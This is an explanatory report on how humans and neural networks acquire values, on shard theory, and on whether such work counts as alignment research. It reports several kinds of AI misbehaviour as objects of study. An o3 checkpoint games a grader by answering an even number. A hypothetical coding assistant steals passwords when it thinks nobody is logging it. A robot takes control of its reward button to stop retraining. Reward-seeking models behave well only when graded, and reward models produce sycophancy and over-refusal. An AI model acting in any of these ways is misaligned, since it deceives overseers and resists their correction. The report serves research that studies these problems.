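# Research on how humans and neural networks acquire values, and whether it is alignment research

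## What is value formation, and why ask whether studying it is alignment research?

Value formation is the process by which a learner comes to care about things through reward, experience and innate structure. Children and dogs go through it, and so, in some sense, do artificial neural networks trained with rewards. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Some researchers study value formation, in both brains and networks, because they think it will help with alignment. Their work raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether it is alignment research, and whether it can help with the most capable AI systems now in use.

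Two language models could both answer programming questions correctly, admit when they fail, and get the same marks on every test, yet have different aims. One aims to help the user. The other aims to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs, and has worked out that the grader rewards correct and honest answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call the second model a reward-seeker in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint study by the AI company OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They point out that the two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

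The difference shows when the grader rewards something other than what the user asks for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, describes how researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. This version was saved late in a training run that included no safety training. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

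Training doesn't separate the two models because the grader scores only what a model produces. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what will score well gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong cue is more varied data. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease; X-rays from enough other hospitals would make that cue useless. Reward-seeking is harder to remove this way because every new training example is also graded. Safety tests are graded too, so a good score on one is consistent with either motive.

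In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, says more generally that internal motivations cannot be deduced from external behaviour, which he sees as the core of the alignment problem. Taken literally, the claim is a little too strong. Højmark and colleagues got evidence about a model's motive from its behaviour by changing what it believed about its grader and watching whether its choices followed. They had to intervene because they could not have identified the motive from ordinary good behaviour in training. The motive matters most where nobody is grading or the grader makes mistakes, because a reward-seeker has no reason to do what its developers want in those cases.

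### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. In *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert uses the example of a thermostat. The learner observes its situation (the room's temperature), takes an action (turning the heater on or off) and receives a score, which is positive if the room stays near the target temperature. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to try things and do more of whatever scores well.

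The number is the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each situation or action gets. Programmers write it for AI systems, while in animals it is largely innate. The learner's *policy* is its way of choosing actions. For the thermostat, a policy might be "turn the heater on below 70°F". For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

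Rewards often come late. A thermostat in a freezing room may have to run the heater for some time before it earns anything, so many learners also keep a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from situation s

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 point, three steps away, and γ is 0.9, the present situation has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

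A learner may take hundreds of steps before a reward arrives, some useful, some pointless and some harmful. *Credit assignment* is the part of learning that determines which of the earlier computations to strengthen and which to weaken. One common method compares the outcome with the value function's estimate. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and those that led to less become less likely.

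For language models, the method can be very coarse. In the form of training that Lambert describes, a whole reply of hundreds of words gets one score. If the score is high, the update makes all of those words more likely, including the ones in sentences that added nothing. It also strengthens whatever processes inside the network produced them. The same score can therefore strengthen a process for working out what would help the user or one for working out what the grader wants to see.

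### Reward, expected reward and values

Three things now need keeping apart, and ordinary English does not help, because "value" does duty for two of them.

Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which a program playing a video game was rewarded with a point for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A value function for this game would be a running estimate of the points to come, and a good one would rise as the player neared the right-hand end. If we judge by what steered its choices, the program cared about going right. When the coin is moved elsewhere, a program like this can run straight past it.

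In this report, a *value* or *motivation* is what a learner has come to care about, as shown by what steers its choices. A value function is a forecast of reward. If a learner uses that forecast to choose its actions, the forecast also does some of the steering. The two are still different kinds of thing, because a forecast can be wrong about how much reward is coming, while a liking for running to the right is not a claim about anything. Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm widely used to train language models, has no value function and instead compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. A model trained this way may still have motivations.

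A learner could still care about reward itself, and the grader-pleasing model comes close to doing so. People disagree about how readily training produces such a learner. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks the necessary conditions are too narrow to apply to future AI systems, while the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

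The distinction between reward and values also changes what an engineer might try. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes two kinds of plan: acting directly on what a future AI wants, or acting on its reward function, which shapes what it wants through learning. Someone who treats reward and values as the same thing would miss the difference between these plans.

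### Where reward enters a language model

The most capable AI models in 2026, called frontier systems, are large language models that have gone through several kinds of training. They learn from most of their training text without any reward.

In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the ones before it in text from the web, books and code. Lambert puts the amount of text at often 5 to 50 trillion tokens. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is not a good assistant. When Lambert gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain, along with scraps of internet boilerplate. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the network on demonstrations of good replies, so that it answers questions instead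 of just continuing the text. This is still imitation, because there is a right next word at each step and the network learns to produce it.

Reward arrives with reinforcement learning, in two main forms that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the task has an answer that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, it doesn't. Nobody can write a formula for "helpful", but people can say which of two replies they prefer. Engineers collect many such comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each reply a score, and the scores turn into a prediction like this:

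probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

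Optimization against the reward model has to be limited because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert lists the familiar results of optimizing too hard: replies grow longer because length scores well, the language model tells users what they would like to hear, and it refuses harmless requests such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. Here the reward function is itself learned and has its own errors, and a model could in principle come to care about anything those errors reward.

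The order of the training stages matters for value formation. The coin-game program was trained with rewards without first learning from any text, whereas a language model is first rewarded after training on a large share of the internet, which includes plenty about users, exams, examiners and people who study only for the test. The ingredients of both motives, helping the user and pleasing the grader, are therefore probably present before reinforcement learning begins, and reward then strengthens one, the other or a mixture. Reinforcement learning is also becoming more important. The International AI Safety Report finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from training after the pre-training stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and Lambert describes 2026 as the year of reinforcement learning on long tasks in which the model acts over many turns.

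### Three bodies of work, and a label

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope and others, holds that reward builds up many separate influences on a learner's decisions, each active in particular contexts. The neuroscience of human motivation studies how inborn drives and a lifetime of learning produce what people want, from food to the good opinion of their friends. Brain-like AGI safety is Byrnes's programme. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he supposes that someone will build an artificial general intelligence that learns on principles like those of the human brain, and asks which reward function would make it care whether people live or die, a question he says no one can yet answer.

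Much of the evidence on value formation comes from studying brains, and Byrnes's programme concerns a kind of machine that nobody has built, so a sceptic could fairly call the whole field psychology. It might still count as alignment research under Ngo's definition, which centres on the study of cognition and of worst-case misbehaviour.

Whether this work counts as alignment research matters partly because it affects funding. *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, an older survey, reported that donors had a lot to give to researchers with a credible case for doing good alignment work, and guessed that researchers' time was scarcer than funds, though this may have changed since. Researchers who seek alignment funding must first show that their work is alignment research. Byrnes has done so successfully. He thanks a donor lottery at the Centre for Effective Altruism for supporting the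 first version of his series, and the Astera Institute and Jed McCaleb for supporting the later versions.

The answer also affects careers. Byrnes describes himself as an AI alignment researcher with a particular focus on brain algorithms, and a young neuroscientist who wants to follow him needs to know that such a job exists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly map of the field, is partly meant to show newcomers their options. Its compilers say they specialize in almost none of the work and spent about two hours on each entry, so they must rely a good deal on what researchers call their own work and could easily miss research that goes by another name.

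Whether to publish research depends on the risk that it will advance AI capabilities, even if it counts as alignment work. Ngo gives reasons to think that alignment work can carry this risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, kept its theoretical work on agents secret because it thought the work might advance AI capabilities. An accurate account of how the brain learns from reward could carry the same risk, since it might help someone build a machine that learns as well as a brain does.

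Being useful to alignment researchers doesn't make work alignment research either. A faster computer chip would help nearly everyone who experiments on neural networks, including alignment researchers, but designing one is not alignment research. A theory of motivation, meanwhile, could meet every condition in Ngo's definition and still offer nothing that an engineer could use on this year's models. The sections that follow therefore answer two questions separately: whether the work meets a definition of alignment research, and whether it helps, judged by what it lets people predict, test or change in a frontier system that they could not before.

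## How does the cognition-centred definition of alignment research work?

In *Defining alignment research*, a post from August 2024, Ngo proposes to sort AI research by what it studies rather than by its effects. Under the obvious approach, sorting by effects, work is alignment research if it makes AI systems better at pursuing the aims people intend, and capabilities research if it makes them able to do more. Ngo argues that nobody can do this sorting reliably.

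He accepts both words as descriptions of AI systems. Language models tend to get better at many tasks together, including tasks nobody trained them on, so it makes sense to discuss a model's general capability separately from its aims. But he objects to applying the same words to research.

### Why not sort research by its effects?

Ngo's examples of work with mixed effects include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models both more obedient and more competent, and interpretability, the attempt to read what a network is computing from its internal activity. A researcher who finds the internal pattern for a concept can use it to inspect the model's internal processing, or can strengthen or weaken the pattern to change what the model does. The second technique is called activation steering, and Ngo expects methods like this to draw more capable behaviour out of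 models.

Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that unaided people can't judge well, has the same problem. Ngo cites a finding that language models acting as critics caught hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless. Catching these errors is good for safety, but cleaner training data also makes a better product.

He thinks this is normal for good research. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that apply to every object on earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to a theory of how all life evolved. A real advance in understanding neural networks should likewise be useful in many areas, most of them hard to predict.

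Even someone who could forecast the effects of research would have to decide which ones are good, and people in the field disagree about that. The harder you think alignment is, the more of the existing research looks useless or harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), roughly holds that alignment is very hard and that much of this research is useless or harmful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has defended work on that method and on language model agents. If research had to have good effects to count as alignment research, the same paper would count for Christiano but not for Yudkowsky.

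Ngo's remaining objection is that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. A team that tunes a model to read invoices, for example, improves performance in a narrow area, and the improvement probably won't carry over to anything else. He calls this applications research, and says there is so much of it that some popular comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading.

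These are good reasons not to label individual papers by their effects, but they don't justify ignoring effects altogether. Ngo himself recommends his two criteria because he expects research that meets them to help prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AGI, which makes the criteria proxies for usefulness.

### Worst-case focus

Most machine learning research aims to raise a model's average performance. Alignment researchers, in Ngo's account, mainly want to prevent the worst things a model might do, which may happen very rarely and mostly when the model expects not to get caught. For example, a coding assistant might do good work in 99,999 sessions, but in one more it detects that nobody is logging its actions and copies a customer's passwords to an outside server. That session barely changes the average, so a team trying to raise the average has little reason to look for it.

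He compares the situation to cybersecurity. Ideally, all software engineers would write secure code and security wouldn't need its own specialists. In practice, security takes different skills and tends to be neglected unless some team has it as a main priority. He thinks even very principled capabilities research will face a similar pressure to give up worst-case performance for average performance.

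Rare misbehaviour is hard to study even in existing models. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, finds only the examples that the testers are clever enough to find. A mathematical proof that a model will never do a certain thing would be better, but Ngo thinks it would take significant breakthroughs to state or prove any useful safety property. He also leaves open whether methods that work on today's models will help with more capable ones.

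### From behaviour to cognition

The other criterion is a scientific approach, which aims to understand how something works rather than mainly to make it work, as engineering does. Ngo regards our poor understanding of neural networks as a core barrier to aligning AGI. He expects the big breakthroughs to be fairly simple, more like a new physical theory with precise predictions than a huge codebase that someone has to check line by line. He is therefore optimistic about automating this research in a way that people can verify.

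"Understanding deep learning" would be too broad a criterion, though. People can rigorously study optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, but Ngo expects most of that work to yield better optimizers without adding much to our understanding of the trained models. Research on value formation also studies a learning process, so the same objection could apply to it, depending on how much it explains about the resulting learner.

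Ngo therefore narrows the criterion to research that tries to understand cognition rather than behaviour, and he takes his terms from the history of psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists held that nobody could scientifically study the inner states of people and animals, and that psychologists should only describe behaviour. B. F. Skinner, an influential behaviourist, experimented with rewarding and punishing animals, which eventually led to reinforcement learning.

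Researchers then found evidence that behaviourism couldn't explain. Jane Goodall, Frans de Waal and others who studied animals saw behaviour that made no sense if animals were pure reinforcement learners. Skinner's 1957 book *Verbal Behavior* treated language as a set of responses to stimuli, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this couldn't explain how people cope with a very wide range of new sentences. Psychologists eventually settled on studying behaviour and cognition together.

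Ngo thinks machine learning is about where psychology was in the 1950s. Most researchers study how training data determines behaviour, and they assume that a model runs on "bundles of heuristics" until someone shows otherwise. He grants that this is sensible for narrow tasks, but it gets harder when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, because predicting its behaviour then requires some idea of what is going on inside it. Researchers avoid studying a model's cognition partly because the methods are less transparent and harder to reproduce. Early ethologists, who watched animals in the wild, were similarly scorned for lacking rigour, but people eventually learned more from their accumulated observations of tool use, power struggles and cultural transmission than from narrow laboratory experiments.

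The analogy is imperfect, because Goodall never looked inside a chimpanzee's brain. Like Skinner, she watched what animals did, but she differed from him in what she was willing to infer. If her work counts as cognitivist, then so does a behavioural experiment that tries to discover a language model's goals, such as the one in which Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader. Ngo, however, places his hopes in the study of networks' internal representations. His history fits better with a looser reading, on which research is cognitivist if it tries to explain behaviour by what goes on inside, whatever methods it uses.

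### The three-by-three table

Putting the two criteria together gives nine kinds of research. Ngo offers a central example of each:

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science (behaviourist)** | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Science (cognitivist)** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

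The columns run from how models usually behave to their rarest and most harmful failures, with the pessimistic case in between. The rows run from making things work, to understanding how training and inputs relate to behaviour, to understanding what happens inside the model.

In the engineering row, scaling means training bigger models on more data. Adversarial robustness means making models withstand inputs that an attacker designed to break them. There is plenty of rigorous science on such inputs, but Ngo keeps the topic in this row because the best defences still seem fairly hacky. The typical attack used to be an altered picture that fooled an image classifier. Now it is often a "jailbreak" that gets a language model to ignore its developers' instructions, and Ngo expects future attacks to make models actively try to cause harm.

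The behaviourist row includes optimization science, which studies how training algorithms work, and AI control. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and they design procedures for getting useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. They don't need to know why the model might cheat, which is presumably why Ngo puts control in this row.

The cognitivist row begins with concept-based interpretability, which looks for internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, such as refusal or deception. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reconstruct the algorithm a network runs, component by component. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and decisions are. It is a slightly odd example of "cognitivist science", since much of it doesn't examine any actual network, but Ngo says that exactly where each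 field belongs is subjective.

Arb Research, which produces the yearly map of the field, used the table to label research agendas in the 2025 edition. It added a fourth approach, "maths/philosophy", for work that supplies concepts to the others, and agent foundations fits more naturally there. It also reinterpreted the columns as assumptions about how hard alignment will be. In the optimistic case, models' written reasoning is faithful and their goals are short-sighted. In the worst case, power-seeking is common and models can deceive people without any practice.

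That is a different question from how rare or severe a failure is. Arb Research labels work that attacks current models to see what they do as "average", although Ngo discusses this kind of testing as a way to find worst-case misbehaviour. Readers therefore can't use an agenda's label in the 2025 review to determine its place in Ngo's original table.

### What counts, and the "and/or"

Ngo defines alignment research as work close to the bottom-right corner of the table, and capabilities research as work close to the top-left. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum and would like more researchers to move towards the alignment end.

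The last sentence of the post is looser. He writes there that when he promotes alignment, he is trying to advance "worst-case and/or cognitivist AI research". Only the agent foundations cell fully qualifies under "and", but the whole right-hand column and bottom row qualify under "or", for a total of five cells out of nine.

Counting steps between cells shows how much this matters, though Ngo never meant the table to be so exact. Concept-based interpretability and adversarial robustness are each two steps from agent foundations and two from scaling, which puts them in the middle of the spectrum. Under the "or" reading, both are fully alignment research. Scalable oversight is also two steps from each corner, but it fails the "or" test because it is neither worst-case nor cognitivist. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does badly on either version, at one step from scaling and three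 from agent foundations, even though it may be the first thing many people think of when they hear "alignment technique".

A writer on the forum LessWrong attributes to Ngo another short version of the definition, in which alignment research focuses *either* on worst-case misbehaviour *or* on the science of AI cognition. This wording favours the broad reading, which matters for research on motivation because much of that research concerns ordinary learning rather than rare disasters.

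Both versions are about *AI* research. Ngo hopes that the directions near the alignment corner will unify into a rigorous science of artificial values, and that the whole table may one day merge into a science of cognition that includes biological minds. But his closing sentence, the one with "and/or", begins "For now, though". A study of human motivation doesn't qualify today just because a later science might include it.

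### A reviewer's amendments

A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* agreed with Ngo's general direction but wanted to redefine his axes. The reviewer would ask whether research explains a mechanism, rather than whether it looks inside a model, since someone can adjust a parameter inside an algorithm and see performance improve without explaining anything. This criterion also resolves the minor difficulty about Goodall, because behavioural evidence can support an explanation of a mechanism.

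The reviewer would also replace "worst-case versus average-case" with "robust versus fragile". It isn't clear what set of situations the average is supposed to cover, and a rare failure may have a systematic cause instead of being bad luck. You need a robust method when even one failure would be unacceptable. Otherwise, a fragile method is good enough if you can fix the system after each failure.

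Two further axes are new. One is precision, which the reviewer considers necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, are precise but reveal no mechanism. The other comes from the observation that alignment is a "two-body" problem. Research should illuminate the human side as well as the AI side, because developers are aligning an AI to a person, or to many people, and people are confused about what they prefer and even about what it would mean to solve a problem without undesirable side effects.

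The reviewer would like to do this with one theory of agents that applies to both, but accepts approaches that treat the two sides differently as long as they address both. Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators are trying to develop such a single theory. Arb Research describes their aim as a mathematical account of intelligent agents, human and artificial, that specifies what it means for two of them to be aligned.

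The two-body demand is the most important of these amendments for research on human values. Under Ngo's wording, such research qualifies only if it is also about AI, or once a future science of cognition exists. The reviewer's amendment includes the human side now. But the reviewer's argument directly supports only the study of what people want, not of how they came to want it. Someone who studies how children acquire their motives would also have to show that the process helps explain the motives they end up with.

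### Definitions by outcome, intention and behaviour

MIRI's conception of the field has always centred on outcomes. In 2001 its researchers used "Friendly AI" to mean the study of how to get beneficial, non-harmful behaviour from AI systems that make real-world plans. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has explained that any technical means of doing this counted, including limiting a system's capabilities or keeping it in a sealed environment. MIRI later used "aligned" to mean something closer to "aimable", which still covers limiting side effects and monitoring.

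Defining alignment research as "whatever produces good results" keeps attention on what everyone ultimately cares about. But this definition barely describes a subject, and anyone who uses it to classify research has to make the forecasts that Ngo considers unreliable.

Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and the alignment problem as how to build powerful systems like that. The definition depends on the AI's intentions, not its knowledge or skill, so an assistant that orders the wrong medicine because it misread the label is aligned but incompetent. This makes motivation more central than it is in MIRI's definition. Because Christiano's definition describes the problem rather than the research, people can accept it and still disagree about which work will help.

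The LessWrong writer who quoted Ngo's shorter definition prefers to define alignment science as the study of "behavioral invariants of intelligent systems", meaning properties of behaviour that stay stable across situations. For example, people are curious, seek company and don't want to fill the world with paperclips, except in contrived cases. With this definition, you can study which properties of a language model's behaviour are stable and what mechanisms produce them without first deciding whether the model really wants anything.

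The writer considered defining the field as the study of cognition and intelligent behaviour, but decided against it because nobody is likely to understand a superintelligence fully with the resources available. People might still become sure that certain behavioural properties guarantee safety, and that a given system has them. This is a fair objection to demanding complete understanding, which Ngo does not do. It is also hard to establish that a system has such a property. Good behaviour under grading could come from a reward-seeker, so researchers need evidence about its cause to find out whether it will continue without a grader. The writer does ask about mechanisms, so the two proposals are closer than they look.

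### Should the researcher's motives count?

One commenter on Ngo's post offered a simpler test, which counts research as alignment research if its main goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replied that under this test you could read all the papers by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher, because you wouldn't know how much alignment motivated him and how much curiosity about neural networks did. Ngo also thinks curiosity has driven most great breakthroughs, and he worries that funders who relied on the test would reward people for professing the right beliefs.

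The commenter answered that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects, since people usually just state them, and that the test was meant to advise researchers on what to work on, not to decide who gets grants. The test is reasonable for that purpose, but it is less helpful to a funder reviewing proposals or to anyone classifying work done for other reasons, as most neuroscience is.

In the same exchange, the commenter saw no particular importance in getting people to switch from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and suspected that it might even do harm. Ngo agreed, and said that the feasibility of a research direction should count as well. So even Ngo doesn't think that a place near the corner of the table settles whether a piece of work is worth doing.

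### What Ngo's 2026 post changes

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, is more pessimistic about the whole field's vocabulary. An ontology here is the set of basic concepts a community thinks with. In the older ontology of machine learning, an AI system got its goals from its reward function, so even the idea of instructing it in ordinary language didn't really fit. The idea of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training, didn't really fit either. Language models have since made both ideas familiar, and Ngo counts this as a win for the alignment researchers' concepts.

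Ngo regrets the effort that alignment researchers put into translating their ideas for machine learning researchers, including his own paper on the subject. His example of a translation that made things worse is "goal misgeneralization", the usual name for what happened in the coin game. The term implies that there was a correct way to generalize and that the program missed it. He thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. The coin game supports his view, since "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels equally well.

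He then applies the criticism to today's alignment community, arguing that too many of its concepts are vague or confused, including "scheming", "AGI timelines" and "alignment research" itself. One reader objected that researchers don't treat scheming as a simple yes-or-no matter. Another said the work on models' "personas" that Ngo praises is unfalsifiable, and thought ordinary safety work at AI companies did more good.

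None of this withdraws the 2024 table. Ngo opened the earlier post by calling the concept of alignment research confused, and he has described that post as underrated. But in 2024 he offered a repaired definition, expecting people to keep using the term, whereas in 2026 he doubts that anyone can think clearly about AGI while relying on it. He now says that real progress comes from building a new set of concepts until it can replace the old one. By that standard, researchers who study how values form would have less reason to care whether their work counts as alignment research, and more reason to care whether their concepts describe AI systems better than the existing ones do.

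## What does shard theory say reward does to a learner?

Shard theory is one attempt to build such concepts. In the twelve forum posts of *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) asked how a learner's history of rewards produces its values. David Udell, who worked with them, explains in his overview of the programme, also titled *Shard Theory*, that they wanted principles that would apply to both people and artificial learners. Pope and Turner think the important step is what a reward changes inside the learner. They think the simplest answer, that a learner comes to want whatever its reward function rewards, or reward itself, skips this step.

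### From a friend's smile to a lasting motive

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of telling a friend a joke and seeing her smile. Seeing the smile activates your brain's reward circuitry. The reward triggers credit assignment, which picks out the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with this friend or to tell the joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. After many such occasions, just having the friend nearby inclines you to stay and talk. Pope and Turner call this influence a friendship-shard.

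According to shard theory, the reward from your friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that came before it, which were about your friend. This happens even if you don't know that your brain has reward circuitry. The resulting shard affects your choice before anyone smiles, and it can keep doing so on a day when your friend is too tired to smile.

Another shard theory example explains how a motive can become about a thing rather than a sensation. A baby starts with something close to a reflex. When she sees a pouch of juice in front of her, she grabs it and drinks. The taste of sugar triggers reward, which strengthens the reflex. Meanwhile, her brain learns to predict what she will see and hear next, and in doing so builds a *world model*, an internal picture of her surroundings that includes objects out of sight. One day she happens to turn around, sees juice that her world model had already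 placed behind her, and drinks it. Credit assignment now strengthens turning around whenever the model places juice behind her. As this happens in more situations, the motive attaches to juice as an object in the world model, wherever the juice is.

Shards also influence plans. A baby who kept turning between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner picture the shards as bidding for plans. The juice-shard might bring to mind a memory of drinking juice, because doing so led to juice in the past. It doesn't search for new ways to get juice, and it is no more likely to use a tactic the baby has never tried than any other random tactic.

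Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain: the cortex starts out roughly random, it learns by predicting its inputs, and it learns from reward. The first is the most contentious because it leaves little room for inborn values. The heritability of many human values is a reason to doubt it.

### One reward, worked through

A very small program shows how this could work in a machine. When a friend is present, the program either tells a joke or stays silent. It has a weight for each action, j for the joke and s for silence, and it turns the weights into a probability:

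probability of telling the joke = e^j / (e^j + e^s)

Both weights start at 0, so the probability is 0.50. Suppose the program tells the joke and receives a reward of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm, the kind of reinforcement learning most often used on language models, then makes the rewarded action more likely by changing each weight as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × reward × slope of log(probability of the joke)

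The slope is how fast the logarithm of the probability rises as that weight increases. It is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for j and −0.50 for s. With a learning rate of 1, j becomes 0.5 and s becomes −0.5. The probability of telling the joke is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), which is about 0.73. A second rewarded joke would raise it to 0.82 and a third to 0.87.

In a business meeting, the program uses a separate pair of weights, which the reward has not changed, so the probability of a joke there is still 0.50. The program has acquired a tendency that depends on context, which is about the simplest thing that could be called a shard. Contexts in a real network share many of their weights, so what the network learns in one context will affect its behavior in others. If the program also used the friend weights at half strength in the meeting, the probability of a joke there would rise to about 0.62.

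Reward appears in this calculation only as a number that scales the update. The program takes in a context and puts out a probability, and it learns even though none of its four weights represents or predicts reward. Rewards that the program never receives have no effect. If silence would have earned 1,000 points, the update after the joke would be the same. A commenter in an online discussion of shard theory gave a larger example involving AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If a glitch would give AlphaStar a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions, AlphaStar would almost certainly never perform that sequence during training, so the reward would never strengthen it.

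This example shows only that a learner can learn from reward without representing it. A large network, unlike one with four weights, can represent reward.

Policy gradients make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the weights may change in a way that creates a new computation. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens whatever computation was active, which was too simple, and he corrected himself in November 2022. He still thinks that updates tend to build on concepts a network already has. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from large furry animals.

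### Will a learner come to want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) discusses what he calls a reward optimizer, a learner that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose getting the reward over eating the pizza. People often confuse a weak claim about such learners with a strong one.

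The weak claim is that a learner trained with reward doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. The joke program is enough to establish this. The claim still matters because some people have treated reward as the learner's goal by definition. Turner quotes standard texts that describe learners as aiming to maximize reward, and says he still believed this after writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory. He adds that a reward function isn't a statement of how good outcomes are. Programmers often reward intermediate steps that nobody values for their own sake, to make learning easier.

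The strong claim is that learners usually won't make reward their main goal. This is a prediction about what training does in practice, so it needs more support. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's thoughts at those moments are mostly about trash, so training strengthens its ways of finding and moving trash. Later it discovers the button and could seize control of its own reward, which is called *wireheading*. But it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. Because it cares about trash, it leaves the button alone, much as someone who loves their family might refuse to try heroin.

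Pope points out that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. This would worry the trainer even though the robot wouldn't be seeking reward.

Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always goes along with reward. He is replying to the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, so it should eventually produce learners that pursue reward. If a program gets a point for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours programs that pursue points, the goal or red things. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing people whose main aim is to spread them.

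Lawrence Chan (2022, writing as LawrenceC) argues in a sympathetic critique, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, that this reply gets weaker as training gets broader. For example, a liking for red objects doesn't help a learner solve a maths problem. With more kinds of task, fewer things always accompany reward, and training will select against learners that pursue an imperfect stand-in for it. Turner concedes that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while it strengthens each task-specific habit only on its own task.

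This is the most serious problem for the strong claim as applied to frontier systems, which learn from rewards on a wide range of tasks. It doesn't prove that they will seek reward, because doing what the user asked also earns reward on most tasks. One reader replied to Chan that programmers will notice reward-seeking and redesign training to avoid it. That would work against crude cheating, but not against a reward-seeker that behaves well whenever someone is grading.

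Turner also questions mathematical results that seem to guarantee a reward-maximizing learner. These results typically assume that the learner tries everything often enough. A learner that did so would end up crossing the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Real learners explore much less, and a clever one can avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

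How far the argument extends depends on the algorithm. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that are *model-free*, which don't plan by simulating the consequences of actions. On his website, he says he would expect similar conclusions for many planning algorithms, but not for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. He suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation while running consists of search. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer gwern's argument that exceptions are much more common than Turner suggests. Critics on this side see model-free learning as just the first step in reinforcement learning, and they object to treating successful planners, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, as minor exceptions.

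Even the strong claim allows that learners may care somewhat about reward. Turner thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat it without the pleasure. He expects capable AI systems to have similar but secondary motives. A defender of the theory, replying to Chan, gave a 2–5% chance that learners will mainly pursue something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they will care about reward to some extent for its own sake. Chan, crediting the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, compares treating reward as the learner's goal to using Newtonian mechanics, since both fail in important cases but are decent approximations in most.

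### What language models changed

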